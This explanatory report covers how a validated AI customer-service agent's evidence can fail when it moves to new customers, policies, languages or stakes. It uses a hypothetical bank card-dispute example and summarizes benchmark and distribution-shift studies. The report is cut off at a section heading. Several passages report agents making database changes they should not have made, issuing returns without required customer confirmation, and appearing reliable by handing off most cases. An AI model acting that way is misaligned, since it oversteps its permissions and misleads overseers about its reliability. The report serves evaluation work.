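# Relying on a validated AI agent after it moves to new customers, policies or risk levels

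## What a validation result covers and how a change of setting can undo it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and talking to people. A tool is a function that reads or changes something in other software, such as a customer's account. Companies use agents to answer support requests, process insurance claims and change bookings. A careful company validates an agent before giving it this work, which means testing it to gather evidence that it does a stated job well enough in a stated setting. The setting is everything around the agent that affects its results, including customers, policies, laws, tools, timing and stakes.

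The setting can change while the agent stays the same. A company may open the agent to a new group of customers, rewrite a policy or let it approve larger sums. Any of these changes can put the agent outside its tested scope, the range of customers, rules, conditions and permissions that the validation covered. Someone then has to decide whether the old results still justify relying on the agent or the company needs re-validation, which means gathering new evidence after the agent or its setting has changed.

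*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) argues that validation must be done for the specific application and its users, and that the underlying language model's general record is no substitute. The model's training data did not include the company's private rules and customers, the supplier may update the model and change its behaviour, and the supplier's guarantees are general, while the company needs assurance about one use. The argument is conceptual, but the same reasoning extends to a change of customers within one application. Validating a bank's application with one group of customers does not automatically validate it for another.

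### What a success rate averages

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to handle card disputes, in which customers contest charges. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the transaction, asks questions, applies the bank's policy and then opens or refuses the dispute. The bank validates the agent on 1,000 disputes from consumers and later considers offering it to small businesses, whose disputes are more often complicated. All the figures are invented.

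| Kind of dispute | Consumer disputes in the test | Successes | Success rate | Share among small businesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 700 | 679 | 97% | 30% |
| Moderate | 250 | 225 | 90% | 40% |
| Complex | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 934 | 93.4% | 100% |

The agent's overall success rate of 93.4% is an average that matches no single kind of dispute. It is close to the rate for simple disputes because consumers mostly bring simple ones. The agent fails on 40% of complex disputes, but these make up only 20 of its 66 failures. The average therefore depends as much on the case mix (the shares of different kinds of case among all those the agent handles) as on the agent. A real test shows the same pattern. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) ran sixteen systems on 555 customer-management tasks from nine business domains. Overall success ranged from 64% to 84%. The leading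 systems had similar overall scores but differed sharply in reliability from one domain to the next, which a buyer who compared only the totals would have missed.

A success rate also depends on the rules that decide what counts as success. Much of the public evidence on this comes from τ-bench, a family of tests in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues built the first version, *τ-bench* (2024), at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It covers a shop and an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent has the policy and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program counts the task as a success only if the database matches the one correct final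 state and the agent gave the customer any required facts. Repeated runs are used to measure pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have tools of their own, such as one for switching off airplane mode. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank with 698 policy and product documents, and *τ-Voice* (2026) moved the tasks to live speech. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* combines these two additions with corrections to the older tasks.

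Even a mechanical check like this one can miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still pass because the final database would look right. Using a different judge can also change the verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) scored the same 2,160 runs of τ²-bench in several ways and found that a language model reading the transcripts agreed with the database comparison only 56.2% of the time. In 11 runs, the agent made a database change it should not have made. The language-model judge passed at least ten of them, while a simple rule that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11. Eleven runs is a small sample, but a bank that validates its agent by having a model read transcripts should probably worry about missing such changes.

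The answer key can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, and measured accuracy rose for all the agents even though they had not improved.

Finally, a plain success rate gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues object that it does not distinguish a harmless formatting slip from a deleted file, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare disaster. The bank's 66 failures might all be clumsily worded letters, or a few might be serious errors, meaning errors whose harm is large or hard to reverse. The success rate would be 93.4% in both cases, so acceptance criteria, the conditions the agent must meet to be used, need more than one number.

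### Four ways a move can undo the result

In symbols, the bank's result is

success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where each w is the share of one kind of dispute and each s is the agent's success rate on that kind. A move can change the shares. It can lower the success rates, either because the right answers have changed or because the agent now works under conditions that nobody tested. Or it can leave the whole sum untouched and raise the harm that each failure does.

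A change in the shares is covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the right answer to each case does not. (In statistics, covariates are the recorded features of a case.) Putting the small-business shares into the formula gives 0.30 × 97 + 0.40 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 = 83.1%. The bank should expect a drop of 10.3 points even if the agent does not change. Out of every 1,000 disputes, the agent would now mishandle 169 instead of 66, and 120 of those would be complex. The 60% figure is the weakest part of the evidence because it comes from only 50 disputes, yet it now carries six times its former weight. The bank is also assuming, without having checked, that complex disputes from small businesses are no harder than those from consumers.

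Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same case. Suppose the bank decides that a customer who disputes a subscription renewal must now show written proof of having cancelled. An agent that keeps opening such disputes without the proof is now wrong, but those cases still count as successes in the old test results. This can happen without any change in the mix of cases, so a bank that monitors only who is calling will not notice.

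The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that an agent can misapply a new policy even when it has the right document. In their banking tasks, the best system succeeded 25.5% of the time when it had to search the documents itself. When they gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, the best score was 39.7%. Models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an undated ranking that includes models from later in 2026, lists a top score of 51.3%, which is double the original 25.5% but still means failure on about half the tasks.

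Untested conditions are a separate problem because the circumstances change while the request and the right answer stay the same. Sierra tested three voice systems on the same kinds of task, first with clean audio and then with accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions. Success ranged from 31% to 51% across the systems on clean audio and from 26% to 38% under the realistic conditions. The surrounding software can matter as much as the line quality. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report on a test called ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another. A validation done in one channel, with one set of software, is evidence about that combination. Treating conditions separately from covariate shift is more useful in practice, because a bank can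 often fix a condition, such as a poor phone line, but cannot choose its customers' disputes. Mathematically, though, a noisy line could be counted as a feature of the case, which would make this a form of covariate shift.

The last way a change of setting can undo a validation result is by making failures more harmful without changing how often they happen. The same 66 failures per 1,000 do more harm if the disputed sums are larger, or if a person used to check each decision and no longer does. On the second point, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Repeating the old test would not reveal the problem, because the score would be the same.

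### Splitting a fall into its parts

Suppose the hypothetical bank runs a pilot with small businesses and finds 76% success, a fall of 17.4 points. The case-mix calculation had predicted a fall to 83.1%, so 10.3 points come from the different mix and the remaining 7.1 from lower success within each kind of dispute.

The two parts call for different responses. For the 10.3 points, the agent is doing as well on each kind of dispute as it did in the tests, and the bank can send complex disputes to staff or work on how the agent handles them. The 7.1 points mean that the old success rates no longer hold for these customers. The bank has to find out why, and it can't do that by reweighting the old results.

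Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a general version of this split for models that make a single prediction. Success rates on cases with the same recorded features can be compared only if such cases occur in both the old and the new population, so they construct a shared population that gives most weight to cases common in both. A case with frequency p in the old population and q in the new one gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q). The fall in the success rate then breaks into three steps: from the old mix to the shared mix at the old success rates, from the old to the new success rates on the shared mix, and from the shared mix to the new mix at the new success rates. The first and third steps measure the effect of the case mix, and the second measures the change within kinds of case.

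Cai and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts from census records whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Their method attributed about 6.3 points of the fall to a change in how the records relate to employment, and only about 2.1 to the different mix of people. They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The method attributed 17.2 points of that fall to cases that were rare or absent in training, and almost none to a changed relation between records and employment. Because they had built both shifts, they could check that the attribution was correct.

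The split can still mislead, as the Maryland example shows. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the records. Marylanders tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. A difference in the population therefore looked like a change in the right answers. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

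The bank's three kinds of case are much cruder than a census record, so the bank runs the same risk. Suppose half of the complex consumer disputes involve one merchant, with 80% success, and half involve several merchants, with 40% success, which gives the 60% in the table. If small businesses bring only disputes with several merchants, success on complex disputes drops to 40%. The bank will record that drop under "lower success within kinds", although a finer difference in case mix caused it. The 7.1 points are best read as whatever the bank's categories don't explain.

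The size of each part also depends on the order of the calculation. One set of pilot results that would produce the 76% is 95% success on simple disputes, 85% on moderate and 45% on complex. With those rates, the same fall divides in three ways:

| Case mix on which old and new success rates are compared | Points due to case mix | Points due to lower success within kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small-business mix | 10.3 | 7.1 |
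| Consumer mix | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| Shared mix of Cai and colleagues | 12.9 | 4.5 |

All three are arithmetically correct. For a bank about to serve small businesses, the top row is the natural choice because it counts lost successes among the disputes the bank will actually receive. But a report that attributes a share of a fall to case mix is incomplete unless it names the mix used for the comparison.

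The method itself has two further limits. If the new customers bring disputes with no counterpart in the old test, there is no shared population, so the split is not valid and those cases need testing. The method also divides up an average loss, so it does not directly apply to the success rate of the worst-served group, and a rise in rare, serious errors could go almost undetected.

### Why agents are harder than single predictions

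The census model gives one answer per person, but an agent works through a sequence of steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Benthall and Clark illustrate this with a system that is right 90% of the time on each step, which gets through four steps without error only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This calculation is a rough guide because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, but it shows why longer cases are more likely to fail. An agent that completes four-step disputes 93.4% of the time needs about 98.3% accuracy per step, and at that same accuracy it would complete eight-step disputes only 87.2% of the time.

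Measured success falls more steeply. When Barres and colleagues grouped their telephone-company tasks by the number of actions required, success fell as the number grew and came close to zero above seven actions. The models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, have long since been overtaken, so their success rates are a poor guide to agents today. A bank should still expect success to fall as cases get longer, because new customers with more complicated problems will lengthen the cases as well as change their labels. It is also doubtful that steps fail independently. Sierra found that voice agents failed most often at authentication. Once the agent had misheard a name or an email address, every later step failed too.

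Agents also act on their conclusions. Visa tested 22 models on shopping tasks in which the right move was sometimes to buy nothing, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. An employee can overrule a wrong prediction about a disputed charge before anyone acts on it, but an agent that reaches the same wrong conclusion may already have cancelled the card or issued a credit. Later steps, and the next employee or agent to open the file, then start from the changed record. A count of failed cases can therefore understate the damage, and a validation that checked only the final message to the customer would miss it.

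An agent's results also depend on how the customer responds to what it says and does. Barres and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the normal arrangement, in which the agent has to talk the customer through the steps, with one in which the agent controls every tool, including the customer's. On the same problems and under the same policy, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower and o4-mini 25 points lower when they had to guide a customer. Success also tended to be lower when the simulated customer was anxious and knew little about phones than when the customer was at ease with the device. New customers can therefore lower an agent's results even if they bring the same problems as the old ones.

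Customers' reactions to the agent also limit the reuse of old test material. In one of Shi and colleagues' banking scenarios, a customer has lost several cards and mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket only if the agent freezes all three debit cards. An agent that acts differently never gets this information and faces a different case from then on. A transcript from the consumer test records how one customer answered one series of questions, so replaying it to an agent that asks other questions tests very little.

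For the case-mix calculation, the bank has to label each dispute as simple, moderate or complex from what it knew when the dispute arrived. If staff assign the labels afterwards, a simple dispute that the agent mishandled, with twelve messages and two wrong credits, may be recorded as complex. The pilot would then show a harder case mix and a smaller loss within each kind of dispute, and the bank would mistake part of the agent's failure for a difference in its customers.

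## Recording what was tested and listing what the move changes

Before the bank can judge whether its consumer results still hold, it needs a record of what it tested. It writes down the tested scope and what the destination requires, then compares the two line by line. Wherever they differ, the bank needs either existing evidence that covers the difference or a new test. The comparison takes no statistics, but later testing depends on it because the bank won't test differences it hasn't listed.

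### The written scope of a self-driving car

Makers of self-driving cars record such a scope as an operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the standard's definition, which is roughly the conditions that engineers designed a driving system to work in. These can include limits on place, weather, time of day and traffic. The ISO vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system that drives only on well-kept, access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather.

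Under Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, the maker must then show that the car drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by giving control back to the driver. The bank would also need to know whether the agent notices when a dispute falls outside the tested scope, and what the agent does next.

An ODD covers more than maps and weather. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list factors from their own work on autonomous vehicles. The excerpt *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) includes traffic laws, social norms, regional differences such as blue stop signs, the freshness of map data, and how often the car is likely to meet each kind of situation, including rare ones that are still in scope. The bank's written scope should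 therefore state the case mix as well as the kinds of dispute.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, adds permission to the conditions. In its example, a robot could get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from entering at certain hours. The paper argues that once an agent acts outside its ODD, every later guarantee lapses, however capable the agent is.

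### How far the idea fits an agent that takes free text

Some of the bank's limits are as easy to check as a road type, because software can read the account type, the country and the disputed sum before the agent sees the complaint. Other limits depend on what the customer writes. A shop owner may start by reporting a simple double charge and mention four messages later that a former employee made it. No filter on the account will catch that, and usually the same language model whose competence is in question has to notice it. A classifier trained to spot out-of-scope cases may not solve the problem either. The three-layer paper acknowledges that checks of whether a case falls inside the boundary may be unreliable when live conditions drift from those used to certify the boundary.

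iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a summary of an ISO standard, notes that a car at level 5, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited ODD. A company that gives an agent an open text box and no written limits is making much the same claim, probably without meaning to. The safety standard UL 4600 has a more useful default. In the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, the example is a street fire with crowds, hoses, falling debris and injured people calling for driverless taxis. Disorder of this kind counts as in scope unless the maker's safety argument specifically excludes it. A bank can treat free text the same way, by assuming that customers will bring anything and then listing each exclusion together with the mechanism that enforces it.

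*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ODD to banking. Its version records the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Because agents can do many more kinds of things than a car can, the paper adds three items: how much the agent does without a person, which actions it may and may not take (also of interest to bank supervisors), and which controls contain it.

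One worked example is an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering in retail accounts. Its scope covers two patterns: splitting sums to avoid reporting thresholds and moving funds rapidly. It explicitly excludes trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell structures and other jurisdictions. The agent may draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. The claim that it is reliable expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools, controls or covered patterns change materially.

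Under this scheme, opening the card-dispute agent to small businesses would ordinarily void the old claim, because the customers are part of the operational design domain (ODD). The scheme works well when software can enforce the limit. If only the agent can recognise the limit, the written scope is an instruction to the agent, and whether the agent follows it needs a separate test. The scheme is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues do not yet know whether two banks would describe the same agent in the same words.

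### Why a benchmark score cannot fill the "tested" column

The record of what was tested needs more than a good public benchmark score. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue that a financial institution should not approve a language-model system on such a score alone. Benchmarks usually test a model or a task in isolation, while a working system also retrieves documents, builds prompts, calls tools and passes cases to staff. A fault in any of these steps can produce a wrong result even with a strong model. Public tasks also leave out the institution's own products, policies and local terminology. Benchmarks written for finance are closer to the real work, but they still reduce it to fixed items with reference answers. Agents also make sequences of decisions, and an agent can skip a permission check and still reach the correct final answer. A newer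 model may score higher and yet refuse different requests or use tools less reliably.

Payzun and colleagues conclude that a benchmark samples known kinds of tasks, which makes it useful for comparing models and for initial screening. For approval, they ask for evidence on the data and on the system's design, performance, governance and technical implementation.

The paper is a position statement from Prometeia, a company that has experience validating such systems in financial institutions, and it does not measure how often a good benchmark score preceded a bad deployment. The complaint about isolation is also weaker for agent benchmarks such as τ-bench, which test tools, policy and conversation together. But these benchmarks use an invented company's policy and tools, so they do not test the bank's own policy, account system or handover (the passing of a case from the agent to a person).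 The "tested" column therefore has to describe the bank's actual configuration. Hsu and colleagues make the same choice, arguing that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts.

### Writing the destination's requirements as a contract

The most detailed scheme for the other column comes from researchers at PwC's AI centre in China and Tsinghua University. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, call the written requirements a contract, with six parts:

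C = (B, G, H, τ, U, L)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the hypothetical bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | Tests that the agent must pass | A fixed set of business disputes with known right answers |
| G | Real paths from start to finish, and the state each must leave behind | A dispute opened in the chat appears in the live business-account system |
| H | Hard rules, which a run either keeps or breaks | No account details go to anyone without authority over the account |
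| τ | Minimum quality levels (no connection with τ-bench) | A minimum success rate on complex disputes |
| U | Authorised users and their circumstances | Owners of small businesses and employees they have named |
| L | Limits on resources | Maximum time and cost per dispute |

A completed run is acceptable only if it follows the hard rules, leaves the right state behind, reaches the quality levels and stays within the resource limits. A run that discloses information to the wrong person fails, however well written the letter is. To qualify for use, the agent must pass every test in B and also meet criteria for its results across the whole evaluation sample. The company sets all these requirements before anyone starts adjusting the agent. If a requirement later changes for a good reason, the company writes a new version of the contract and reports the change separately from any improvement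 in the agent.

Each requirement then gets one of four dispositions. *Preserve* means the requirement still applies as it stands. *Transform* means it changes form but keeps its meaning, through an approved conversion. *Add* marks a new obligation. *Retire* removes an old one, and only with authorisation. The dispositions prevent evaluators from penalising an agent for a difference from the old setting that is correct in the new one, and prevent an obligation from disappearing because the new process has no place for it.

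Transform is probably the easiest to get wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a report built on weekly totals that must now show monthly ones. A week can span two months, so monthly totals generally can't be calculated from weekly totals alone. The agent has to return to the daily records, or use an approved estimate and disclose it. If it divides each week's total evenly, the figures will look plausible but rest on an assumption that nobody approved. Every ratio, table and conclusion that uses those figures also needs rechecking.

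Each requirement gets a result of PASS, FAIL, UNKNOWN or NOT RUN. UNKNOWN means that someone ran the check but the evidence was insufficient or contradictory, and NOT RUN means that nobody ran it. A single UNKNOWN or NOT RUN on a mandatory requirement prevents full qualification. Passing a test with a simulated tool does not count as a pass for the real one. When the agent hands a case to staff, the record needs one entry for whether it handled the case safely and another for whether it completed the case. An agent that rightly passes a dispute to staff has handled it safely but has not completed it. Without both entries, an agent could look reliable by declining most of its work.

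The contract comes with a version record that lists the model and its supplier, the settings, the surrounding software and tools, the data, the reference answers, the contract itself and the checker that scores the results. If the company cannot confirm which model the supplier actually ran, the record lists the model as unverified. The contract, the checker and the agent each have a separate change history. In an example from Liu and colleagues' own material, rescoring 19 old outputs raised the number of passes from 10 to 12, although the agent had done nothing new.

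Definitions need versions as well. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) recommends tying every ODD description to one version of its vocabulary and making clear any change in meaning when the description moves to a new version. If the bank's staff redefine "complex" between the consumer test and the pilot, the same word will appear in both columns but refer to different disputes.

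### What the audits found

Liu and colleagues examined records from existing experiments for differences that overall scores did not show. In one experiment, two models each labelled what the user wanted in the same 100 requests. The original model got 75 right and its replacement got 79. The replacement was right on seven requests that the original got wrong, but wrong on three that the original got right. Those three would matter if any of them concerned a mandatory requirement. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and repeated runs of the unchanged system would help to show whether they are. The researchers relied on the labels they were given and could not confirm which suppliers' models had produced the answers.

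Another audit covered 60 financial reporting records, all generated from one invented set of facts. The records came from five configurations, each run three times on every combination of two report profiles and two data splits. Fifty records met the full reporting contract, two were unreadable and three were missing. The other five passed a check of the numbers but failed the contract, with two failures involving identities and three involving date rules. The date specifications conflicted, so some of the fault may lie with the contract or the checker, which gives a bank reason to check its written requirements too.

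The last audit covered a web-shop test with 57 tasks and three attempts at each, for a total of 171 attempts. The system hit its usage quota in 132 of them, so only 39 ran. Of these, 27 returned the right web addresses, and 25 also used the required format. The success rate on addresses is 15.8% of all attempts, or 69.2% of completed ones. Neither figure measures the agent's ability on the full test, because 44 of the 57 tasks never ran. A correct address also does not prove that the agent placed an order.

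These audits support keeping separate counts of losses, contract failures and unrun tests, but they do not show that the procedure works. Liu and colleagues, who propose it, say they have not shown that it improves deliveries or lowers costs. None of the audited experiments followed the full procedure, the controlled comparisons have been planned but not run, and the researchers accept that a simpler method may be enough. For the bank, the case for the comparison is simply that an unlisted difference is unlikely to be tested.

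### The scope table for the card-dispute agent

The hypothetical bank's comparison might look like this before its pilot with small businesses. All the entries are invented.

| Requirement | Tested with consumers | Needed for small businesses | Disposition | Result for the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide disputes correctly | 1,000 disputes, 5% of them complex; 93.4% success | 30% complex | Preserve | UNKNOWN: only 50 complex disputes in the test, none from a business |
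| Deal only with people entitled to raise a dispute | The cardholder | The owner or a named employee | Transform | NOT RUN |
| Hand over disputes about a charge by the firm's own employee | Did not arise | Required | Add | NOT RUN |
| Explain consumer rights in refusal letters | Required | Not needed, if the legal department agrees | Retire | UNKNOWN: no ruling yet |
| Record the decision in the account system | Live consumer system | Live business system | Transform | NOT RUN: staff tried only a simulated copy |
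| Stay within the credit limit | Software blocks larger credits | Same limit, same block | Preserve | PASS: the block worked on business test accounts |
| Hand over difficult cases to the right staff | Consumer team | Business team | Transform | FAIL: test cases reached the consumer team |
| Use the recorded model and instructions | Versions in the test log | Same versions | Preserve | PASS: identifiers match the log |

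Only two of the eight lines pass, even though the agent has not changed and its headline result is 93.4%. The table shows that the bank has to fix the handover and test it again, try the live business system, get a ruling on the letters and collect more complex disputes from businesses. Each line should also record who set the requirement, when it takes effect, how to check it and what happens to the release if it fails. A change in one line can require a check on another. For example, if a named employee can now raise a dispute, the bank must check which account details the agent may show that employee.

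Exclusions belong below the table. Suppose the bank excludes foreign-currency accounts and disputes that are already in court. Software can screen out the accounts automatically. A court case will come up only in the conversation, so the bank has to test whether the agent recognises one and hands it over.

### How the comparison can fail

The most obvious weakness is that people list only the differences they think of. Koopman and Fratrik warn that no list of this kind is likely to be complete, and Hawkins makes the same point about every published ODD vocabulary. An omitted condition may never enter the safety work. Underwriters Laboratories describes the lists in UL 4600 as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add their own items. The bank's table omits the number of merchants in a dispute, although the earlier example showed how much a difference in that number can lower success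 on complex disputes.

Some changes in assumptions are hard to see because both columns contain the same words. "Staff approve each credit" may describe a careful check in the consumer team and a quick click in a busier business team. Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent by what the approval records show, so if reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. A company can test its reviewers by inserting harmless but wrong proposals, blocking them from taking effect and counting how many the reviewers catch.

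Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it affects the system's behaviour, using operating experience as a guide. The bank could apply this by asking its business-disputes staff to read the 66 failed consumer cases and say which features would be more common among their own customers. Their answers would add knowledge that the consumer test's designers may not have had, though the list would still be incomplete.

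A second failure is to count untested paths as passes. The simulated account system in the table is a typical case, because it may accept an entry that the live system would reject. Similarly, if a policy gives the agent read-only access but its credentials let it change records, someone who fills in the table from the policy will wrongly enter a pass. The agent's own checks are also weak evidence. In one set of 400 financial question-answering runs that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 376 passed an internal check but only 238 met the strict standard for success. If both totals refer to the same runs, at least 138 passed the check without succeeding. The bank should therefore report results for every line it planned to test and include the unrun ones in the total.

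The comparison also can't identify the cause of a drop when two things change at once. Suppose the supplier replaces the model in the same week that the bank admits its first small businesses, and the success rate falls to 76%. The case-mix calculation predicted 83.1%, and the 7.1-point shortfall could come from the customers, the model or both. Payzun and colleagues would treat the new model as a controlled change and test it on previously accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. Those tests would show whether the new model is worse at the old work, but not whether it has particular trouble with small businesses.

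To separate the causes, the bank needs to run both models on both consumer and small-business disputes, under the same policy and with the same tools. Liu and colleagues propose a similar four-way design for separating the effect of a new model from that of changes to the software around it. If both models reach about 76% on the business disputes, the replacement is probably not the cause. If the old model reaches 83% and the new one 76%, the replacement probably is the cause, and the consumer results show whether the new model is worse in general or only with businesses. This works only while the old model is available, so the bank should find out when the supplier will replace it before setting a date to admit the small businesses. If the supplier will not move the replacement date, the bank can admit them later.

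## Testing the agent with new customers

The case-mix calculation for the hypothetical bank assumed that the agent would do as well on a small business's simple dispute as on a consumer's. That may be wrong, because new customers may talk to the agent differently. They may write in another language or dialect, leave out facts that the old customers volunteered, argue harder for an exception, or need more help to act on the agent's answer. The bank can't detect these differences by reweighting the old results, so it has to test the agent with the new customers or a good substitute for them. Much of the recent research is about whether a language model playing the customer is a good enough substitute.

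### The same tasks with different people

A tester can isolate the effect of the customers by keeping the agent and the tasks fixed and changing only the people who talk to the agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues did this in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), using 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, gave each person four tasks with written instructions, and applied τ-bench's usual check to the results. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 or older had only 22.

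| Participants | Success, ages 18–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55 and over | All ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| India | 46.2% | not tested | not tested | |
| Kenya | 43.5% | not tested | not tested | |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | not tested | not tested | |

The largest gap, 11.2 points between the two American groups, remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. A company that grouped these customers by country would have seen 45.2% for Americans and 46.2% for young Indians, and might have concluded that it made little difference who the customer was.

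With AAVE speakers, the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. It could, for example, return the wrong item for a shop customer or dispute the wrong charge for a bank customer. Wrong or missing information in the agent's answers was about equally common in both groups.

The study can't show how much of the gap comes from dialect itself, because the recruitment paired dialect with race. It also covers only one old model and one kind of business, so the bank can't use the 11 points as an estimate for its own customers.

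Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of them and the agent alone for 24.5%. Some of the customer errors probably come from role-playing, since a participant who skims the instructions can forget a request that a real customer would care about. But real customers misunderstand questions too. If a shop owner misreads a question and the agent then disputes the wrong charge, the bank still has to correct the dispute.

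### Customers who leave things out

The largest gap between a model's ability and its customers' results, with the customers falling short, comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to respond to short medical scenarios as if they were experiencing them. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

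When the models received the whole scenario directly, their answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, their answers included one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants' own final answers included one in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without an assigned model as for those with one.

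Success therefore fell at two points. First, the models did not receive some of the facts they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Second, many participants did not use a correct suggestion when they got one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so participants had to pick the right one from mostly wrong suggestions.

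Small differences in wording could also change the advice a great deal. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

These three models gave advice but could not change accounts, and newer models have since replaced them. An agent that opens a dispute itself also gives the customer one less chance to make a mistake. But the bank's agent still depends on customers at both points where Bean and colleagues found losses. An owner may not mention that a former employee made the charge, and may not understand which document to send. The bank should therefore check whether the agent asked for the missing fact and whether the right document arrived in time, not just whether the transcript shows the agent listing the required documents correctly.

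### Customers who use another language

Opening an agent to speakers of another language can mean translating only the conversation, or also the policy, the database and the descriptions of the agent's tools. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested these choices separately in *SEATauBench*. They adapted the shop, airline and telephone-company tasks of τ²-bench to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, keeping the underlying tasks and correct final states the same. They ran each task three times with each agent.

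| What the researchers translated | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62% |
| Conversation | 61% |
| Tool descriptions | 55% |
| Conversation, tool descriptions, policy and database | 51% |

The tool-description result covers two models and the others cover three, so the steps are not exactly comparable. With everything translated, success ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin.

The small loss in the second row gives a bank reason to try keeping the policy and tools in English while the agent talks to customers in their own language, but not yet to expect a loss of one point. A language model played every customer, and the share of conversations in which it made a critical error rose from 21.0% in English to between 23.1% and 30.8% when everything was translated. Some of the fall in the agent's success may therefore come from the simulated customer's errors.

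Translation errors may also explain some of the gap. The experiments used a version of the material that predates 2,894 reviewer-approved corrections. Agents solved 95.6% of the shop tasks at least once in nine attempts in English, but only 82.5% in Indonesian. Nguyen and colleagues examined tasks that agents had solved only in English and mostly found agents leaving work with several steps unfinished, but they could not rule out that the translation contributed.

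The averages also hide reversals. Qwen3-235B, an open model, had the highest success rate on shop tasks in English, at 59%, and the lowest when everything was translated, at 25%. English success correlated strongly with average success in the other languages, at 0.90 to 0.96. It predicted much less well whether an agent that solved a task once would solve it every time, with a correlation of only 0.49 for Thai. These correlations come from just nine combinations of model and domain. English results may help the bank choose which models to try in Thai, but they can't replace testing in Thai.

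Checking only that the agent's Thai reads well is also not enough, because it will miss most of the agent's mistakes. In every arrangement, the most common mistakes were leaving out a required action, breaking a rule and misreading the request. When everything was translated, the two most common kinds each occurred about six times per 100 agent messages, while tool calls with wrong details occurred less than once per 100.

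### How far to trust a simulated customer

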